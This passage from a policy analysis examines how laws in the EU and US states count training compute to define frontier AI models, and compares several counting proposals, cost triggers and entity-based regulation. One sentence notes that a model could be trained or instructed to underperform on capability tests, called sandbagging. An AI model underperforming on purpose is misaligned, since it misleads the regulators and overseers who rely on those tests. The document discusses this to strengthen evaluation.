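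The counting rule will hardly matter for the next flagship models of the largest companies. If frontier compute kept growing fivefold a year from Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 operations in July 2025, the largest run in mid-2026 took about 2.5 × 10^27. Pre-training alone would exceed the states' threshold even if it were only a tenth of that. *Trends in AI* puts the computing capacity of xAI's Colossus 2 data centre at 1.5 million H100s. At 40 per cent utilisation, it would perform 10^26 operations in less than two days.

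What counts as training compute will matter more for companies some way behind the leaders. A firm that can afford 6 × 10^25 FLOP of pre-training and relies on another company's model for data has the same problem as the example model's developer. A growing firm will soon pass the threshold however the disputed items are counted, but new firms will keep reaching this range as chips become cheaper. A developer can also choose to keep its models just below 10^26 FLOP indefinitely, in which case every disputed item affects how large a model it can train.

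Many of the small versions that leading companies sell are already close enough to the EU's 10^25 threshold that the compute used to run a teacher model can decide their classification. In the American states, this compute will start to matter as small models approach 10^26, but mainly for the duties attached to each model, because the developers will already be covered through their flagship models.

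Models that rely mainly on reinforcement learning will raise different disputes. Suppose a developer pre-trains a base model with 2.0 × 10^25 operations, then uses 6.0 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, of which 1.5 × 10^25 goes to rollouts and 4.5 × 10^25 to updates. Without any synthetic data, the total is 8.0 × 10^25, which is below the states' threshold. Running a reward model of the same size over every rollout adds 1.5 × 10^25, and the total of 9.5 × 10^25 is still below the threshold. Training a value function of the same size adds another 4.5 × 10^25, which raises the total to 1.4 × 10^26, above the threshold.

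The EU's method excludes the value function's training and gives a total of 9.5 × 10^25 operations, while a broad reading of California's text includes it and makes the model a frontier model. For the example model, by contrast, the EU's method gave a higher total than the narrow reading of California's text because of synthetic text. As reinforcement learning grows relative to pre-training, the treatment of auxiliary models such as the value function could decide more cases in the American states than the treatment of synthetic data.

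## Choosing a counting rule

Legislators are still writing definitions of frontier models. The American AI policy group ARI (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have each published a blueprint for federal legislation and that Congress is considering its own measures. A drafter could end most disputes about how to count training compute by naming the contested activities in the text, but deciding which of them to include is harder.

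A good counting rule should track capability, so that models with similar abilities get similar treatment. It should also resist evasion, be easy to apply and not discourage safety work. These aims conflict. For example, counting the compute used to generate synthetic data tracks capability better and stops developers from moving compute out of the training run, but a developer that generated the data with another company's model may have to estimate that model's size.

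### Counting what depends on the model

Erben and colleagues propose a presumption that computation counts as training compute if it directly contributes to the final model's parameters. They prefer a general presumption to a list of techniques because regulators cannot predict new training methods and would have to keep revising the list. Computation that only prepares inputs, such as generating rollouts, would also count if those inputs depend on the model's current state.

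For the example model, this test includes pre-training and reinforcement learning, for a total of 9.2 × 10^25 operations. It excludes the synthetic text, the abandoned branch and the teacher's training, so the model stays below the American states' threshold of 10^26.

Erben and colleagues would also let developers skip detailed tracking of small items that together use less than 20 per cent of the total. They chose that figure because it is roughly the error left after averaging two estimates of the same run. They add that thresholds differ by factors of ten, so errors of this size seldom matter, but they do matter near a threshold. The proposal's wording suggests that an untracked item enters the total only if the regulator asks for it. Under a threshold of 10^26 operations, a developer that used 1.2 × 10^26, 19 per cent of them on small items, could then report 9.7 × 10^25 and fall below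 it. A safer rule would let developers estimate small items roughly but require them to add those estimates to the total.

The proposal also has a gap when developers combine existing models. If a developer builds one mixture-of-experts model from ten models trained with 10^25 FLOP each, Erben and colleagues would by default count only the largest model's training compute, because the combination mostly reuses abilities that its parts already had. But if the developer averaged the ten models' parameters, Erben and colleagues would add up the training compute of all ten. They concede that developers could hide compute by choosing the mixture-of-experts method. The European Commission's rule on reused weights avoids this problem by counting the compute used to train all the weights.

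### Counting everything a project spends

In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) propose counting all the compute a developer uses to make a model, including data preparation, discarded branches, recomputation and the training of teacher models. They argue that any narrower rule gives developers a reason to move work into the exempt activities.

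Casper and colleagues' main example is DeepSeek's V3. The company reported a direct cost of less than $6 million, which left out the cost of training V3's teacher model, R1. Casper and colleagues concluded that the true cost was much greater. DeepSeek's later figures weaken the example. V3 and R1 share a base model, and the reinforcement learning that DeepSeek reported for R1-Zero and R1 cost about $284,000 at $2 per chip-hour, or about 5 per cent of $6 million. Failed attempts and experiments could have cost far more, but DeepSeek has not published those amounts.

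Casper and colleagues exempt open resources that a developer obtains free from others. The compute behind an open model or dataset is often impossible to trace, and anyone can already use its capabilities. Their total therefore measures the developer's own compute rather than all the compute that went into the model. If a company adds 7 × 10^25 operations of training to another firm's open model, which took 4 × 10^25 to train, the total under their rule is 7 × 10^25. Under California's law, it would be 1.1 × 10^26.

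A developer could exploit the exemption by publishing its own half-finished model and then building on it. Casper and colleagues suggest still counting the compute used for any model the same developer released within, for example, six months before the new project began. A developer could avoid this rule by waiting longer. If the example model's developer published its base model and started reinforcement learning seven months later, the new project's compute count would start at zero.

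To make such a broad count auditable, Casper and colleagues would require an itemised report that justifies every estimate and exemption, much like a company's financial accounts. The report would help a regulator see what a developer had left out, but it would not show how to divide compute shared between models. If the example model's teacher also trained nine other students, counting the teacher's full 1.8 × 10^26 operations towards each student would make all ten frontier models. Casper and colleagues accept that some ambiguity is inevitable, particularly for basic research that benefits several projects.

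### Separate rules for separate loopholes

In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) propose a separate remedy for each technique that lets a developer reach the same capability with less training. They wrote before California enacted its counting rule, when it was unclear whether fine-tuning counted as training compute in the United States.

They would count fine-tuning only if it exceeds 15 per cent of the original training compute. The figure comes from a scaling law for pre-training. Loss in the underlying experiments varied by about 1 per cent, so they treat a 2 per cent improvement as the smallest they can reliably detect. The extra compute needed for that improvement is 14.4 per cent, which they round up:

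0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

Ignoring fine-tuning that uses less than 15 per cent of the base model's compute would spare regulators from tracking very light modifications. When the rule was proposed, the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models alone. But reasoning training does not follow the scaling law for pre-training. Reinforcement learning used less than 15 per cent of the base model's compute for both o1 and R1-Zero, so the rule would have ignored the stage that made them reasoning models. It would also create a sudden jump in the compute counted. A model with 9.0 × 10^25 operations of pre-training would stay at that total if fine-tuning used 14 per cent as much compute, but rise to 1.04 × 10^26 if it used 16 per cent. The state laws now count fine-tuning of any size, so adopting this rule would narrow them.

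For distillation and similar reuse of a trained model, Pistillo and Villalobos offer two options. A law could cover every student model whose teacher exceeds the threshold, or it could lower the threshold tenfold for students, to 10^25 in the United States and 10^24 in the EU. Either would cover the example model. The first option would also cover a small university model fine-tuned on a few thousand of the teacher's answers. The second would avoid that, but the law would need to specify how much training on a teacher's output makes a model a student. Otherwise, a developer that took 1 per cent of its data from another model would face a threshold ten times lower than a developer that took none. As training on model-written text becomes common, the lower threshold could come to apply to most models.

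There is also little evidence for a tenfold reduction. Pistillo and Villalobos infer it largely from how much smaller some students are than their teachers, but a smaller student does not always match its teacher. In the one direct comparison they plot, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60 per cent less compute. That would justify a United States threshold of 4 × 10^25, which the example model still exceeds.

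Pistillo and Villalobos's last remedy for training concerns model expansion, in which a developer adds untrained parameters to a trained model and continues training. The enlarged model learns faster than one trained from scratch. Studies have found compute savings of 20 to 76 per cent, mostly in models the size of BERT and GPT-2, which are tiny by current standards. Pistillo and Villalobos would lower the American threshold to 5 × 10^25 for expanded models, or to 2 × 10^25 as a precaution. If the example model had been expanded from a smaller one, its pre-training alone would exceed both figures. But it is not obvious why expansion should have its own threshold when better data and better algorithms also save compute and don't have one.

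One proposal would also adjust for the compute used to answer questions, measured per request so that a model's popularity does not affect the result. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP that used a thousand times the usual compute per request would count as though it had been trained with about 10^26 FLOP. A developer can change the compute allowed per request in a moment, so the model's legal status could change just as quickly.

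The table applies the main proposals to the example model, using the American threshold and units of 10^25 operations.

| Proposal | Total | Threshold | Frontier model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erben and colleagues | 9.2 | 10.0 | No |
| Casper and colleagues, teacher from another firm | 11.2 | 10.0 | Yes |
| Casper and colleagues, teacher trained for the project | 29.2 | 10.0 | Yes |
| Pistillo and Villalobos, fine-tuning rule only | 9.2 | 10.0 | No |
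| Pistillo and Villalobos, lower threshold for students | 9.2 | 1.0 | Yes |

The best simple count probably lies between the first two proposals. It would include all the compute a developer runs or buys for a particular model, including compute used to generate private synthetic data, because the developer can record it as it is used. It would exclude the compute used to train a teacher model, because nobody can sensibly divide that among the student models. A separate rule would cover strong distilled models. The European Commission's method is close to this, though it omits the compute used to train value functions alongside the model.

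### Whether to exempt safety work

Casper and colleagues would exempt work done only to reduce risks to society, as long as it does not also improve capabilities. Their examples include filtering child sexual abuse material out of training data, training a model to refuse criminal requests, and testing for national security risks. A developer would have to justify each exemption in its itemised report.

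The broad count makes an exemption more necessary, because it would otherwise include safety tests. An exemption would mainly affect refusal training under the Commission's method, which already leaves out evaluations.

An exemption would matter most for a developer that does a lot of safety training, but Erben and colleagues' objection that safety training is hard to separate from capability training applies there too. A narrow exemption for testing and for filtering out harmful data would be easier to check. Refusal training could still count, since it has usually used too little compute to push a model over a threshold.

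### When operations have unequal value

All these proposals specify which operations to count, but give each one the same weight. Researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind argue that this plain sum is becoming a poor guide to capability. With a small amount of reasoning training and more time to answer, o1 scored 95 per cent on a set of hard mathematics problems, compared with 50 per cent for GPT-4o.

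They add that updating the threshold could account for better pre-training methods, but probably not for a changing mix of training methods. The value of reasoning training may depend on the base model and the reward model, so its effect cannot be measured in isolation. Two models with the same total compute could therefore differ greatly in ability, and no single threshold would be right for both.

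A drafter might respond by giving reinforcement learning a higher weight. For the example model, in units of 10^25 operations, the weighted total would be:

6.0 + (weight × 3.2)

Any weight above 1.25 on reinforcement learning compute makes the example model a frontier model, but choosing the weight is difficult. Suppose reinforcement learning that uses a tenth as much compute as the base model's pre-training improves the model as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute would. The weight would then be 90, and the example model's total would be 2.9 × 10^27 operations. That total is hard to believe, because returns usually diminish, so a weight based on a small first stage of reinforcement learning would exaggerate the value of a large one.

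The available measurements are too unreliable to set a weight for reinforcement learning compute. Epoch AI's first estimate of this compute for R1-Zero was 5 to 20 times too high, so a weight based on it would have been too low by the same factor. The gains from reinforcement learning also vary by subject.

To set a weight, researchers would need to take base models of several sizes and train copies of each with different amounts of reinforcement learning or further pre-training. They would then compare the copies on a wide range of tasks, including dangerous ones, with the same limit on answer length. Experiments on small models may not predict results at the scale the laws address, and experiments on large models are very expensive. Erben and colleagues raise the possibility that regulators could pay for targeted experiments of this kind to measure efficiency gains.

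A separate trigger for reinforcement learning would avoid the need for a weight. A law could cover any model trained with more than 10^26 operations in total, or more than 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning. The example model, with 3.2 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning, would qualify. But R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took at most about 1.1 × 10^23 operations, roughly a hundredth of that trigger. A trigger low enough to include it might also cover many unremarkable models. The law would also have to define reinforcement learning broadly enough to cover rollouts that a developer stores and trains on later. Before choosing a number, legislators would need evidence that models gain worrying abilities around a particular amount of reinforcement learning, and that this amount is similar for different base models.

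Epoch AI and its co-authors still consider compute thresholds useful, because the most capable models will probably continue to be those trained with the most compute. A plain sum of training compute can therefore serve as a first filter, as long as the law does not treat it as a measure of how dangerous a model is.

### Using cost as a second trigger

Casper and colleagues would set separate thresholds for compute and cost and cover any model that exceeds either. A developer could lower its compute total by paying people to write data instead of generating it with a model, which uses a lot of compute but can be cheap. Doing the reverse could lower its spending. The two figures also provide a check on each other. A company that buys answers from another firm's model may not know how many operations they took, but it has a record of what it paid.

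In SB 1047, by contrast, the cost test could only exclude models. At $2 per chip-hour, the example model's pre-training cost about $84 million and its reinforcement learning about $78 million. If cost were a separate trigger, these two expenses alone would put the model over a $100 million threshold, whether or not synthetic text counts.

Counting by cost also gives reinforcement learning more weight, because generating rollouts leaves chips partly idle. In the example, 10^25 operations cost about $14 million in pre-training and $24 million in reinforcement learning, so a reinforcement learning operation counts about 1.7 times as much as a pre-training one. However, that weight reflects inefficient hardware use, not added capability, and it would fall if engineers kept the chips busier.

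Erben and colleagues consider cost thresholds workable but see little advantage in them. It is unclear whether the total should include staff and experiments, and cost estimates are very uncertain. Erben and colleagues also cite research finding that the price of an operation falls by a factor of about 1.35 each year. At that rate, a fixed budget would buy about 4.5 times as many operations after five years, so legislators would have to adjust a cost threshold for falling prices as well as for better algorithms.

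### Capability tests and regulators' decisions

The choice of counting rule doesn't affect the result of a test of what a model can do, so the example model would get the same score whether or not the developer counted the discarded text. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* points out that a definition based on capability also avoids the risk that compute will stop being a good proxy for capability.

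Tests have other weaknesses. Erben and colleagues note that results can change with the wording of a question, and that a low score may mean only that the testers failed to draw out an ability. Developers could also train or instruct a model to underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. Combining varied tests into one score would make sandbagging harder, but the results would still come too late for a law that requires safeguards from the start of training.

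Compute thresholds and testing work better together than alone. A law could require standard tests for any model above a fairly low compute threshold, and impose the heaviest duties only on developers whose models score high. A mistake in counting compute would then subject a developer to unnecessary testing, or let it avoid testing, but would not decide its full legal status.

A regulator can also designate models individually, as the Commission can in the EU, but developers need to know the criteria to plan around them. ARI claims that the Trump administration regularly uses unspecified criteria to block releases of frontier models. The EU's Act at least lists the factors that the Commission must consider.

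*Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* describes another option, regulating models because they are unfamiliar. Under American chemical law, regulators similarly keep a register of known substances and apply special rules to any others. A model would leave the frontier category once regulators understood its abilities and risks. This fits the ordinary meaning of "frontier" better than a fixed number does, but someone would have to decide when a model had become familiar enough, and companies might disagree.

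### Regulating the developer

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that statutes should cover large AI developers instead of particular models or uses. Epoch AI and its co-writers also suggest rules for organisations, partly because these avoid having to define each kind of compute. Casper and colleagues see a case for regulating developers or families of models when several models share a base.

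Suppose a law covered any company that spent more than $1 billion a year on computing for AI research and development. The company would not have to assign that spending to particular models, so the law would not need a rule for attributing a teacher model's training compute to its student models. Moving compute from training to synthetic data or abandoned branches would not reduce the total. On Denain and Wu's figures, OpenAI would have been far above this threshold in 2024, while MiniMax and Z.ai would have been well below it.

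Those two companies also show the main drawback of a spending threshold. A firm that learns from others' research or distils their models can produce a capable model for much less money, and the threshold would miss it. A threshold low enough to include such firms could also capture large companies that use AI only to rank advertisements or recommend films. Legislators would have to define AI research spending and add up the spending of affiliated companies, much as they now have to define training compute.

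The American laws already use revenue to decide which frontier developers have the heaviest duties, but a company must first pass the compute test. A drafter could instead select developers by their spending, and use a compute threshold only to add smaller companies that train a very large model. General duties, such as maintaining a risk framework and protecting employees who report problems, would then apply to the whole company. The law would still need to define which models require a transparency report, but a mistake in counting compute would have much less effect.

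### Raising the EU's threshold

Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU's threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP. They think a compute threshold works best for identifying the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and that the current one covers too many, including older models that probably pose no systemic risk. Their projections for dates up to August 2026 range from 25 to 2,007 models above 10^25 FLOP. A regulator with limited staff could not examine hundreds of models thoroughly, and the Commission could still designate a dangerous model below the new threshold.

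The main argument against raising the threshold is that better algorithms make models at any given level of compute more capable each year. If the aim is to cover a fixed level of ability, that would justify lowering the threshold. Raising it makes sense if the aim is to follow the leading models. Erben and colleagues favour this aim, which fits the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the most advanced models'. But the Commission would then have to use designation to cover strong models that no longer met the threshold.

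A higher threshold would also bring the American states' counting disputes to the EU, where the example model's classification would then depend on how much of its discarded text came from failed experiments. A threshold of 10^26 would not keep the number of models within the intended 10 to 20 for long either, since Epoch AI's central forecast is about 30 models above that level by the start of 2027.

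Erben and colleagues also consider a moving threshold of one tenth of the largest known training run. Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4 would put the threshold at 5 × 10^25, and the example model would exceed it on pre-training alone. If an undisclosed run had reached 2.5 × 10^27, the threshold should be 2.5 × 10^26, and the example model would be well below it. Companies could influence the threshold by choosing what to disclose. Erben and colleagues therefore lean towards continuous assessment by a permanent expert body. They also suggest reviews twice a year, with published projections to help developers plan their training.

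### Who can change the definitions

The Commission can raise the EU's threshold itself, but agencies in California and New York cannot change their states' thresholds without the legislature. If one state's legislature amended the counting sentence, California, New York and Illinois would no longer share the same wording.

The power to change a threshold may not be enough to keep a legal definition useful, as US export controls on supercomputers show. In the 1990s, the controls defined a supercomputer by how many operations it could theoretically perform each second. Ordinary computers improved so quickly that the Clinton administration had to raise the threshold repeatedly. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, the measure itself eventually became obsolete, and for several years the controls were ineffective at best.

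A federal agency would need clear authority to avoid the same problem. It normally has to publish a proposed rule and consider public comments, which can take several months to several years. Since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*, courts no longer have to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. In 2011, under the old approach, a court upheld the Department of Energy's decision that a "small electric motor" could have up to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers had argued for a limit of 1 horsepower, and a court today might agree with them.

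An agency that decided synthetic data was part of "the original training run" could face the same kind of challenge. Congress could prevent such a challenge by expressly authorising the agency to define training compute. If the statute let the agency change only the number of operations, as SB 1047 would have done in California, the agency could move the threshold from 10^26 to 10^27 but might not be able to add a trigger for reinforcement learning or a capability test.
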